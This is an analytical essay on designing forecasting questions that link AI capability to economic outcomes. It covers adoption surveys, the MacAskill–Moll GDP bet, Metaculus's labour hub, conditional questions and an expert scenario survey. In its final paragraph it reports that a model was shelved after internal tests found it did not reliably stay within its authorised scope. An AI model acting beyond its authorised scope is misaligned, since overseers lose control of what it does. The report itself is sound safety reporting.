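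The criteria also have to specify whether to count firms equally or weight them by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that these firms employed 32% of workers. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which Allen also describes, 78% of workers were at firms with AI. About 27% of the firms in that survey had at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in the Census survey, though this may not explain the whole gap. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small firms that had been through its training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). "Most American businesses use AI" could therefore be true or false in 2026 depending on which firms were surveyed. The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI stayed between 17%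 and 20% from mid-December to early May.

### From users to hours

Counting users gives the same weight to a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month and one who works with it all day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly academic survey, 41% of US workers had used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. AI-assisted work hours are a better measure of how much of the economy's work is done with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a baseline estimate of about 4% of US work hours in November 2024, and the median expert expected 18% in 2030.

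Hours still measure uptake, and uptake can be high with almost no economic effect. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese article, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% reported that it had not affected their employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The average effect on sales per employee was a 0.29% gain. A forecaster who had inferred job losses from the 69% adoption rate would have been wrong, although executives may not notice small changes and most of the three years came before the latest AI agents.

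### Official statistics that come late or never

A question about the unemployment rate for October 2025 could not be resolved, because BLS never published that rate. It comes from a household survey, which the agency could not carry out during the government shutdown. BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* states that the agency will not collect the survey responses retroactively. As Bloomberg Government's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported, the agency did recover the month's payroll figures, which come from employers, and published them with November's. A question about October's payrolls therefore resolved on 16 December instead of 7 November, more than five weeks late.

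The shutdown also delayed the first productivity estimate for the third quarter of 2025 from 6 November to 8 January. Question writers can add a clause that moves the question to the next month or quarter for which the agency publishes a figure. They should also say whether the first estimate or a revised one counts. That choice rarely matters for a distant threshold, but it can decide a question about whether productivity growth will exceed 3%.

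### The growth bet of August 2026

Five people have bet on GDP, the slowest measure in the table. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will win if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho will win otherwise. US growth per head has typically been about 2% a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which they agreed on X on 15 and 16 August. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, odds of 4:1, so it breaks even at a probability of 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%. MacAskill's side should therefore think the chance is higher than 20%, and Moll's side should think it is lower.

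Moll posted the clause about recessions, which requires growth to be measured from the previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. Suppose a deep recession cut GDP per head from 100 to 85, and a year later it was back at 98. GDP per head would have grown by 15% in a year, but Americans would still be slightly poorer than before the recession. Under Moll's clause, this would count as 2% below the peak rather than 15% growth.

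MacAskill posted the bet's clause that only humans count as population. If statisticians counted AI systems as people, GDP could rise sharply while GDP per head stayed flat. In a country with equal numbers of humans and AI systems, for example, counting both would give half the GDP per head that the bet's definition gives.

If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate for that quarter, so that an early error of a few tenths of a point does not decide the bet. Once the bet is settled, later revisions do not reopen it. Read literally, these rules slightly favour the fast-growth side, because until early 2034 a large enough upward revision to an old quarter could still win the bet for MacAskill's side, but a downward revision could not undo a win. If BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but the parties have not chosen one, which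 would have been easier to do before anyone knew which choice would favour them.

A bet on a single threshold also discards information. If GDP per head grew by 14% every year from the end of 2026, it would be two and a half times as large by the end of 2033, but Moll and Ho would still win the bet.

A "no" would leave people who agreed on the odds with very different views about AI. Suppose that Aisha and Tomas both think 20% is exactly right. Aisha gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2033 AI will be able to do any desk job as well and as cheaply as a person, and a 40% chance of 15% growth if it can. Tomas gives 25% and 80%. Neither expects such growth without that AI. After a "no", their probabilities that the AI exists should be:

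Aisha: 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 37.5%

Tomas: 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 6.25%

Tomas would be nearly sure that AI had fallen short. Aisha would still think there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI could do every desk job and that regulation, scarce power or old habits were holding back growth. In practice they would also look at the AI systems of 2034, but without an agreed test they could easily disagree about what those systems could do. A capability question, written now and resolved by a test, would settle that disagreement. The answer matters for safety because AI that could do every desk job could be dangerous even in an economy that grew by 2%.

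### Metaculus's labour hub

In April 2026 Metaculus opened a much larger collection of impact questions. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) draws on a tournament of 93 questions about American jobs, wages, working hours, degrees and productivity. Most have horizons in 2030 and 2035, and some resolve on figures for 2027. These were some of the median forecasts on 18 October 2026, with changes relative to 2025:

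| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −0.04% | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Software developers | −1.1% | −6.6% | −11.0% |
| Registered nurses | +3.1% | +8.3% | +13.3% |
| Labour productivity | not asked | +15.3% | +29.3% |
| Share of workers using AI daily | not asked | 53% | 66% |

On 5 June, the Metaculus medians for total employment were −0.8% for 2027 and −2.0% for 2035. Since then, forecasters have become less worried about next year and more worried about the next decade, which would make sense if they now expect larger but later effects. Some of the change may just reflect who was forecasting, since only 30 to 50 people answer most of these questions.

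Official projections are much more optimistic. BLS expects total employment to grow by about 3% over the decade, and BLS (2026) projects 15.8% more software developers in 2034 than in 2024, an increase of 267,700 jobs. BLS already allows for AI, and expects adoption of AI tools to fuel strong job growth in computer and mathematical occupations. This weakens Metaculus's argument that AI causes most of the decline its forecasters predict, because the argument treats the 3% as a baseline for a world with little or no AI. The gap of nearly 27 points between the two long-range forecasts for developers is therefore a poor estimate of AI's effect, and seems to reflect a disagreement over whether AI will create or destroy developer jobs.

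None of the hub's questions resolves on what AI can do. The closest is a conditional question about total employment if progress on AI benchmarks stagnates, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. The median forecast for 2035 is a 0.8% decline under that condition and a 3.3% decline without it. This suggests that forecasters attribute most of the decline to AI that does not exist yet, although 40 people answered one question and 53 the other. Metaculus plans to compare answers to both questions from the same group of its professional forecasters.

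However, the hub has no question about how likely stagnation is, so its −11% figure for software developers is as ambiguous as Ines's and Marek's growth forecasts. The figure would be easier to interpret if the same people also answered C.

### Resolution criteria for I

Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* asks for a whole distribution of outcomes. This is more informative than a yes-or-no question, and an author with patient forecasters should prefer it. A yes-or-no version is easier to pair with C, and it can use the hub's source, the BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a yearly series covering about 830 occupations. Metaculus notes that BLS advises caution in using the series for trends, partly because its classifications change. To address this, the hub converts later figures back to the 2025 classification.

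*Will US employment of software developers in May 2030 be at least 10% below its level in May 2025?*

1. **Source.** The national estimates, for all industries together, in BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics.
2. **Occupation.** Software Developers, code 15-1252 in the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification. Computer programmers, testers and web developers have their own codes and don't count. Self-employed developers don't count either, because the survey leaves them out.
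3. **Threshold.** The May 2030 estimate divided by the May 2025 estimate is 0.9 or less, without rounding. The author prints the May 2025 figure in the question before it opens.
4. **Cause.** Any cause counts, including a recession or a move of work abroad.
5. **Reclassification.** If BLS has changed its classification, the organiser uses the official conversion table to restore the 2018 definition. If that table splits an occupation without giving shares, the organiser works out the highest and lowest counts it allows. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, they settle the question.
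6. **Revisions.** The organiser waits 60 days after BLS publishes the May 2030 estimate and uses the figures that then stand for both years. Later revisions don't reopen the question.
7. **Missing data.** If BLS has not published an estimate for May 2030 by the end of 2031, the organiser uses the one for May 2031.
8. **Fallback.** If BLS ends the series, or clause 5 leaves the answer open, the organiser compares the annual averages for 2025 and 2030 in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. If that survey has no comparable count, or has not published one by the end of 2032, the organiser cancels the question.
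9. **Date of the fall.** The organiser also records the first May in which employment was at least 10% below its May 2025 level. This does not affect the resolution, but it provides a date for measuring the lag.

The code in clause 2 comes from *Data sources for Software Developers* on My Next Move, a US careers site. Clause 5 is likely to matter because a committee chaired by the BLS is revising the classification for 2028 (BLS, 2024). Changes within firms are harder to guard against. Employers might stop hiring "software developers" and give the same work to people with other titles. Metaculus's forecasters list the consolidation of developer roles as a reason for uncertainty. A companion question could count the broader group 15-1250, which also includes programmers, testers and web developers. It would cover moves between those jobs, but not into management.

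A single year is better for I than "any year before 2031", which would let one bad estimate or a brief recession settle the question. A single year also allows a direct comparison with the hub's forecast for 2030. However, the answer would come late, since BLS would normally publish the May 2030 figures in about April 2031.

### Published forecasts for I

The hub's median for software developers in 2030 is −6.6%, and the middle half of the distribution runs from −20.4% to +6.5%. A fall of 10% lies between the lower quartile and the median, so the forecast implies a probability for I of between 25% and 50%. Linear interpolation between those two points gives 44%, but such distributions are usually denser near the median, so about 40% is probably closer. The earlier worked example used a much lower probability for I, 22%.

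Professional forecasters on Metaculus disagree about how directly capability will lead to job losses. In *Software Developers*, Nathan Metzger calls software development "#1 on the chopping block" and sees almost no chance of legal protection for it. Adonis da Silva finds it plausible that AI will be excellent at software development within two years without eliminating the jobs. Another forecaster on the Metaculus hub cites a precedent for slow displacement. Employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital photography had made most of their work obsolete. I requires only a fifth of that decline over the same length of time, so the precedent could equally support a higher or a lower probability for I. However, demand for photographic processing was collapsing, while demand for software is growing.

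TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, found that developer employment was still rising as productivity grew, because real software output was growing even faster, at about 9.3% a year. At that rate, output would rise by 56% from 2025 to 2030. For employment to fall by 10% over that period, output per developer would have to rise by 73%, or about 11.6% a year. If AI made software cheaper and customers ordered more of it, productivity would have to grow faster still.

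An AI system that met C could plausibly make developers that much more productive, but only if firms quickly reorganised their work around it and demand failed to keep up. TPRI calls its recent data series short and only suggestive, so 9.3% is a rough guide. Still, a 40% probability seems a little high for a fall that must appear in the May 2030 figures. A probability nearer 30% is easier to defend, and it should rise if the yearly counts for 2026 and 2027 show developer employment falling while software output keeps growing.

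## Asking for economic outcomes at a given level of capability

The chance of C by the end of 2028 is about 80%, and the chance of I, a fall of at least 10% in US developer employment by May 2030, is about 30%. These two numbers barely constrain how I depends on C. A forecaster could give both while thinking I is impossible without C and 37.5% likely with it. Another could give the same numbers while thinking I is certain without C and 12.5% likely with it. Telling these forecasters apart requires asking how likely the impact is at a stated level of capability.

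There are two common ways to ask for economic outcomes at a given level of capability. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the chance of an impact if a capability is achieved, and again if it isn't. In a scenario survey, they read descriptions of several levels of AI capability and estimate how likely each is and what the economic outcome would be under it. Both formats fix the date of the outcome, so finding out how long the impact takes to arrive requires a separate question.

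### The conditional pair

Leila, an invented forecaster, gives C an 80% chance. She gives I a 34% chance if C happens and a 14% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance of I should therefore be:

0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 14% = 27.2% + 2.8% = 30%

The organiser should also ask her for the overall figure before showing her this sum. If she says 45%, she has contradicted herself, because no weighted average of 34% and 14% can exceed 34%. An answer of 20% would fit her two conditional answers only if she gave C a 30% chance, so she would have to revise at least one of her answers.

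"If C happens" covers every way C could resolve yes, so Leila has to average over futures where a system passes in early 2027, which gives firms three years to react, and futures where one passes in December 2028. A forecaster who pictures the AI arriving tomorrow will probably answer too high. "If C doesn't happen" also includes futures where a capable system exists but nobody publishes an evaluation of it in time.

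Once C resolves, the organiser cancels the question whose condition failed. If C happens, the employment figures for 2030 will be some evidence about Leila's 34%. But nobody will observe what employment would have been without C, so neither her 14% nor the 20-point difference between her answers can be tested.

### Why the difference is not the effect of C

It is tempting to read those 20 points as the amount by which C raises the chance of job losses. They could equally come from something that causes both. Suppose that Leila pictures a hundred equally likely futures, and that what matters in them is whether investors keep funding AI:

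| | Futures with C | Futures without C | Chance of I in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding continues | 70 | 5 | 38% |
| Funding dries up | 10 | 15 | 6% |

She thinks that while funding continues, large technology companies will cut developers to help pay for data centres, whether or not any AI passes an eight-hour test. So within each row, C does not change the probability of I. Yet among the 80 futures with C, she expects I in 70 × 0.38 + 10 × 0.06 = 27.2, or 34%. Among the 20 without C, she expects it in 5 × 0.38 + 15 × 0.06 = 2.8, or 14%. These percentages match her two answers, even though C has no causal effect on I.

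The bias can also run the other way. A recession might prevent C by cutting AI companies' funding, while also putting developers out of work. The difference between the two answers would then understate the effect of C. That difference may also reflect other capabilities that accompany C. An AI that can do a day's programming is probably also better at reviewing code and dealing with customers, and those skills might do more than programming to reduce the number of developers.

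Whether this matters depends on who is asking. A labour ministry that wants to know how many developers may need unemployment benefits can use the 34% as it stands, because that is the forecast if C happens, whatever the reason. A regulator considering a delay to such systems to protect jobs needs the causal effect, and would be wrong to expect the delay to lower the chance of I by 20 points. The organiser can get closer to the causal effect by asking both halves of the pair twice, once assuming that funding continues and once assuming that it dries up. Under each assumption, Leila would then give the same chance of I with and without C. However, this removes only the common causes that somebody thought to ask about.

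### From one threshold to whole scenarios

C concerns one kind of work, but a forecast for the whole economy depends on what AI can do in offices, laboratories, homes and factories. Writing a conditional pair for each would quickly become unmanageable. A scenario combines these abilities into one description.

Thirty economists, policy experts and forecasters worked through scenarios of this kind at Threshold 2030, a conference that Convergence Analysis and Metaculus hosted in Boston in October 2024. The organisers presented three possibilities for 2030: better versions of existing systems, AI that beats people at 95% of well-scoped tasks, and AI that beats people at all cognitive work. Attendees set aside their own views of which was likely and described the economy in each scenario. Their unemployment projections for the third went as high as 40%.

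On Metaculus, however, the same people based their forecasts on their own expectations instead of the scenarios, and most of their numbers were cautious. They expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a stable labour share of world income by 2030. These forecasts don't contradict the essays, but they leave the same ambiguity as Ines's and Marek's growth forecasts. To resolve it, we would need each person's probability for every scenario and their economic forecast under each one.

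Karger and colleagues collected both. They described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, of which these are the main points:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories, with human assistants, that make rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
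| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels, including the film and the contracts |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home, at human speed and without help | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

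Respondents were told that the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using what exists. In the scenarios, an AI system has a capability only if the computation costs no more than a suitable human professional's 2025 salary for the same amount of time, and if the system is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

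Few real outcomes would match one column in every row, so respondents had to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy experts judging the outcome at the end of 2030. They then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This makes the question answerable, but forecasters must predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology. If software reached the rapid column while robots stayed in the slow one, the panel might well choose "moderate", even though that description would fit neither software nor robots.

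Software may already be heading that way. If freelance jobs were like METR's test tasks, a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours would satisfy the slow scenario for 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, the month the survey closed. Real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, so this comparison overstates what the model can do, but software in 2026 still looks a lot like the slow scenario.

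### Who took part and what they forecast

The sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues often group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". The survey took about eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists were also more junior and more likely to be European than the people invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups.

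On average, the economists assigned a 38.6% chance to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%, while the public gave them 40.8% and 18.1%. All the groups thought the rapid scenario was the least likely.

Respondents then forecast the economy, first unconditionally and then under each scenario. Participation means the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The growth figures are yearly averages for the five years up to the start of 2030 or 2050. These are the medians:

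| Group | Forecast | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Economists | Participation | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | Participation | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
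| Superforecasters | Participation | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | Participation | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For comparison, GDP growth averaged 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, and labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. No group's median is close to the 20 to 30% growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, even in a scenario where AI can match the best human minds and robots can work in any home. However, the economists were very unsure about growth in that scenario. Karger and colleagues report that the economists' 80% interval for growth around 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%.

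Slow uptake partly explains this. The median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24% of work hours in 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 10% overall. Growth of 3.3% would be less surprising if people used AI in only a quarter of their working time, even if it could outperform every freelance software engineer.

The paper also converts the gap between scenarios into a number of jobs. Economists expected participation of 59.2% in 2050 under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. The difference is 4.2 points of about 270 million people, or roughly 11 million, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways, so the gap isn't a clean causal effect. Leila's 20 points have the same weakness, and the 10 million figure would be less likely to mislead if it always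 appeared with this caveat.

### Checking the forecasts against each other

Anyone who gives probabilities for the scenarios, a forecast under each, and an overall forecast has given more numbers than necessary. The surplus makes it possible to check for mistakes. The economists gave the rapid scenario 14% and expected growth of 3.3% under it, but 2.5% overall. If x is average growth under the other two scenarios:

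0.14 × 3.3% + 0.86 × x = 2.5%, so x = 2.37%, or about 2.4%

The economists' medians were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these average 2.33%, so the economists as a group were close to consistent.

The check is only approximate, because the formula holds for means and the survey collected medians. Suppose someone gives a 14% chance to growth of 30% and otherwise expects exactly 2.4%. Their median is 2.4%, but their mean is 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 2.4% = 6.3%, so their medians fail the check by a wide margin even though their forecasts are consistent. Group figures add another problem, because the economist with the median overall forecast may not be the one with the median forecast under rapid progress. The 14% is also a mean, while the economists' median probability for rapid progress was 10%.

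The overall median still can't lie outside the range of the medians under the scenarios, and Karger and colleagues enforced this rule. They emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent, let them revise, and dropped any forecast that still broke the rule. They also flagged forecasts that ranked the scenarios in an unexpected order or gave implausible values, such as growth above 30%, but kept those answers if the respondent stood by them. This process lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%. They didn't contact members of the public for revisions, and the paper's chart of growth forecasts uses only 261 of the 401 public respondents.

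### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists' forecasts differ because the economists expect different levels of AI capability or because they expect different effects from the same level. They split the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) between these two sources of disagreement.

They started by fitting a curve to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. For GDP growth they used a normal curve. Respondents had given only medians for slow and moderate progress, so the researchers merged these two scenarios. They worked out the mean and variance that the merged scenario must have for the person's overall forecast to be consistent. Finally, they pooled everyone's curves and divided the total variance into four parts:

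| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| People expecting different outcomes from the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| People giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

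Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty individual economists report, not from disagreement between them. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about capability for 0.3%, a ratio of more than 50 to 1.

To calculate the 0.3%, the method squares the difference in pooled growth between the rapid scenario and the merged one, then multiplies it by the variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress. The published figures imply a difference of about one percentage point of growth. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 6.7% probability, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20%. With a one-point difference between scenarios, that disagreement changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a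 spread of 1.6 points.

The method can also find that forecasters disagree more about capability than about its effects. In an invented example in the paper's appendix, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects 8% growth if it happens, while B gives it 10% and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, they expect 2.0% and 2.4%. Disagreement about capability contributes 11% of the variance here, and disagreement about effects only 3.1%, because both forecasters expect much higher growth under rapid progress. In the real survey, most economists thought the scenario would make little difference to growth. The finding that they disagree mainly about effects therefore partly reflects that most of them expect modest effects.

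### Do they disagree about the AI or about the economics?

The paper contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected published estimates of how much AI would add to growth, such as 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. He concluded that the forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about its present impact, how fast it will spread, or how well it can substitute for people.

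Published models differ in the way he describes. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's very low estimate with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu considered only near-term adoption, while Korinek modelled AI that can do nearly everything people do. Each could accept most of the other's economics without changing his own figure. But modellers don't necessarily model the AI they think is likely, so such papers are weak evidence about why people forecasting the same future disagree.

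For that, one participant's answers offer a better test. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) is a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey. The blogger no longer had those answers, and so published the ones from a nearly identical survey in February 2026: 3% for slow progress, 48% for moderate, 49% for rapid, and median growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Suppose that the median economist adopted these probabilities but kept the economists' own growth forecasts for 2050, which were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%:

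0.03 × 2.0% + 0.48 × 2.8% + 0.49 × 3.5% = 3.1%

Complete agreement about AI in 2030 would raise the economist's estimate from 2.5% to 3.1%, leaving a gap of about 29 points. On this evidence, Karger and colleagues are clearly right.

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the finding for 2030 but disputes it for later years. The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, while the long-range growth forecast covers 2045 to 2049. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. Many economists probably imagined much weaker AI in 2045. Bayesian Investor and these economists would have given different growth forecasts under the same scenario. The method would have counted this as a disagreement about economics, although it is at least partly about what AI will be able to do. The survey therefore can't settle the dispute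 with Cunningham about 2050.

The 2030 figures have the reverse problem. Respondents forecast growth up to the *start* of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI a year later, at the *end* of 2030. The 3.3% under rapid progress therefore reflects the weaker systems that firms would have had before then. This makes a small difference between scenarios almost inevitable, and that small difference keeps the contribution of capability at 0.3%.

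Merging slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI capability. The economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17% to 60%. People who expect mostly slow progress and people who expect mostly moderate progress will forecast different growth for the merged scenario, and the method counts this as disagreement about effects. The error is probably small. If people's probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 points, and moderate progress adds 0.6 points of growth, the contribution is (0.3 × 0.6)² = 0.03, or about 1.5% of the total variance of 2.23. Moving that amount from effects to capability would still leave effects accounting for much more of the variance.

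The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10%, a level that the AI experts' 90th percentile under rapid progress reached. Although the cap limited the forecasts of people who expect AI to transform the economy, it probably reduced the lead of effects over capability rather than creating it. Suppose that nine in ten economists expect growth of 3% under rapid progress and one expects 30%, while all expect 2.4% otherwise. Cutting the 30% to 10% makes the variance from their disagreement about effects 15 times smaller. It also narrows the difference between the scenarios' average forecasts from 3.3 points to 1.3, which makes the contribution of capability only about six times smaller. The cap would have favoured the paper's conclusion only if high forecasts had been common.

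A filter in the calculation is more worrying. The researchers removed anyone whose answers implied an impossible negative variance for the merged scenario. For growth in 2030, this removed 22% of the AI experts. Some of them had probably contradicted themselves, but the filter can also remove a consistent forecaster. For example, someone might give even odds to rapid progress and be nearly certain of 10% growth with it and 2% without. Their 10th and 90th percentiles are about 2% and 10%, and a normal curve through those points has a standard deviation of 3.1. The true figure is 4, because all the probability sits at the two ends. The curve understates the spread, so the calculation fails and the filter removes the forecaster. This is most likely to happen to people who think that everything depends on how capable AI becomes, who are the people who would have supported Cunningham. The researchers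 concede that the fitted curves may be at fault in some of these cases.

Respondents also saw an earlier panel's estimates for the scenarios (29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid) before giving their own, which may have made their probabilities more similar. The interface also prominently displayed historical economic data, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept growth forecasts too close to the past. Who agreed to take part could matter just as much. Bayesian Investor points out that only 30 AI industry professionals completed the survey, from a list of about 2,200, and suspects that those who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take part.

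In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to a second sample, its standing panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5% for 2030. This fits the view that beliefs about capability hardly affect growth forecasts. It can't confirm that view, because if rapid progress adds only one percentage point of growth, ten more percentage points of probability should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 points.

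The survey shows only that getting economists to agree about AI in 2030 would barely bring their forecasts for that year closer together. It doesn't show that they would still disagree if they agreed about AI in 2045, so Cunningham may still be right about 2045. His claim is also more plausible for people at AI companies, whose most extreme views the survey may have missed, as its authors say.

Bayesian Investor goes further and doubts that anyone can separate capability from diffusion more than ten years ahead. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology because they have to retrain staff and change habits. AI that could found and run its own companies would have no staff to retrain, and could take customers from slower firms. The blogger suspects that most respondents never considered this. This is a good objection for scenarios like the rapid one, where AI agents can manage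 a film studio as well as a competent chief executive. It is weaker where the obstacle is getting a licence or a power connection, or a law that requires a human signature, since a company run by AI would face the same obstacles. Survey designers could ask respondents to forecast what share of output will come from firms with almost no human employees.

### Choosing the condition

These problems suggest that in a conditional question, the date of the capability should come before the period in which the outcome is measured, but not long before it. Questions C and I follow this rule reasonably well. C has to happen by the end of 2028, and question I compares employment in May 2030, so firms have at least 17 months to react while AI has little time to become very different.

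The condition should also be narrow enough that two people who accept it are imagining similar AI. C has no upper limit, so "if C happens" covers both a system that barely manages a day's work and one that manages a month's. Splitting C into bands by the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2028 gives a small set of scenarios that a published measurement can settle without a panel. Leila might answer:

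| Longest 80% time horizon | Probability | Chance of I |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 20% | 14% |
| 8 to 40 hours | 50% | 25% |
| Over 40 hours | 30% | 49% |

Her answers for the two upper bands average to her earlier 34%, and the overall chance of I is still 30%. But the separate answers show that she thinks I is nearly twice as likely if AI can do a week's work as if it can only do a day's. Someone else might also answer 34% but give the same chance in both upper bands. The two would then disagree about how further progress would affect employment, and the original pair of questions would not have shown this. The drawback is that the evaluator needs even longer tasks than C requires.

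## Stating the expected lag

Leila's 34% is for May 2030 only. She might expect any job losses from AI to come within two years of C or not at all, in which case her figure for May 2038 would be about the same. Or she might expect most of the losses in the 2030s, and give 80% for May 2038. A labour ministry would plan very differently in the two cases. To tell them apart, it has to ask about the lag, the time from the resolution of the capability question to the event named in the impact question.

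### From a finished system to a published figure

Several delays with different causes make up the wait. In this invented history of C and I, each event ends one of them:

| Event | Date | Wait since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finishes an AI system that can do a day's programming | January 2027 | |
| METR publishes a result that meets C's threshold | March 2027 | 2 months |
| The developer releases the system | June 2027 | 3 months |
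| Half of US software teams have reorganised their work around it | December 2029 | 2 years 6 months |
| Developer employment is 10% below its 2025 level | May 2031 | 1 year 5 months |
| BLS publishes the May 2031 figure | April 2032 | 11 months |

C counts only released models, so it resolves in June 2027. The lag from then to May 2031 is 3 years and 11 months. The full wait, from the finished system to the published figure, is 5 years and 3 months. Because the same history supports either number, anyone who quotes a lag needs to say which events it starts and ends with.

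The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process in a similar way in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "invention" for developing new AI methods, "innovation" for making products from them, "adoption" for a person or firm deciding to use a product, and "diffusion" for the wider spread of use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising firms. Different evidence bears on each stage. Benchmarks track methods, while judging whether a product is useful requires trying it with professionals in realistic conditions, and judging how far it has spread requires measuring how much people use it.

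Adoption can also be slow because a system is less capable than it seemed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. A hospital that refused to use the tool would have looked like a slow adopter, even though refusing was the right decision. If firms ignore a system that meets C, someone should check how well it works on the firms' own code before blaming the delay on their habits.

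### When the developer holds a system back

A company can decide suddenly to delay a release or to end the delay. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

Suppose a pair of questions had asked whether an AI system could find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, and what share of US security firms would use one to do so. An evaluation of the unrestricted Astra could resolve the capability question as yes while the share stayed near zero. The low share would not show how quickly security firms adopt new tools, because most of them would have had no access to this one. If OpenAI widens access as planned, the share could jump within weeks.

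Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers couldn't have adopted it that month, even if they had wanted to.

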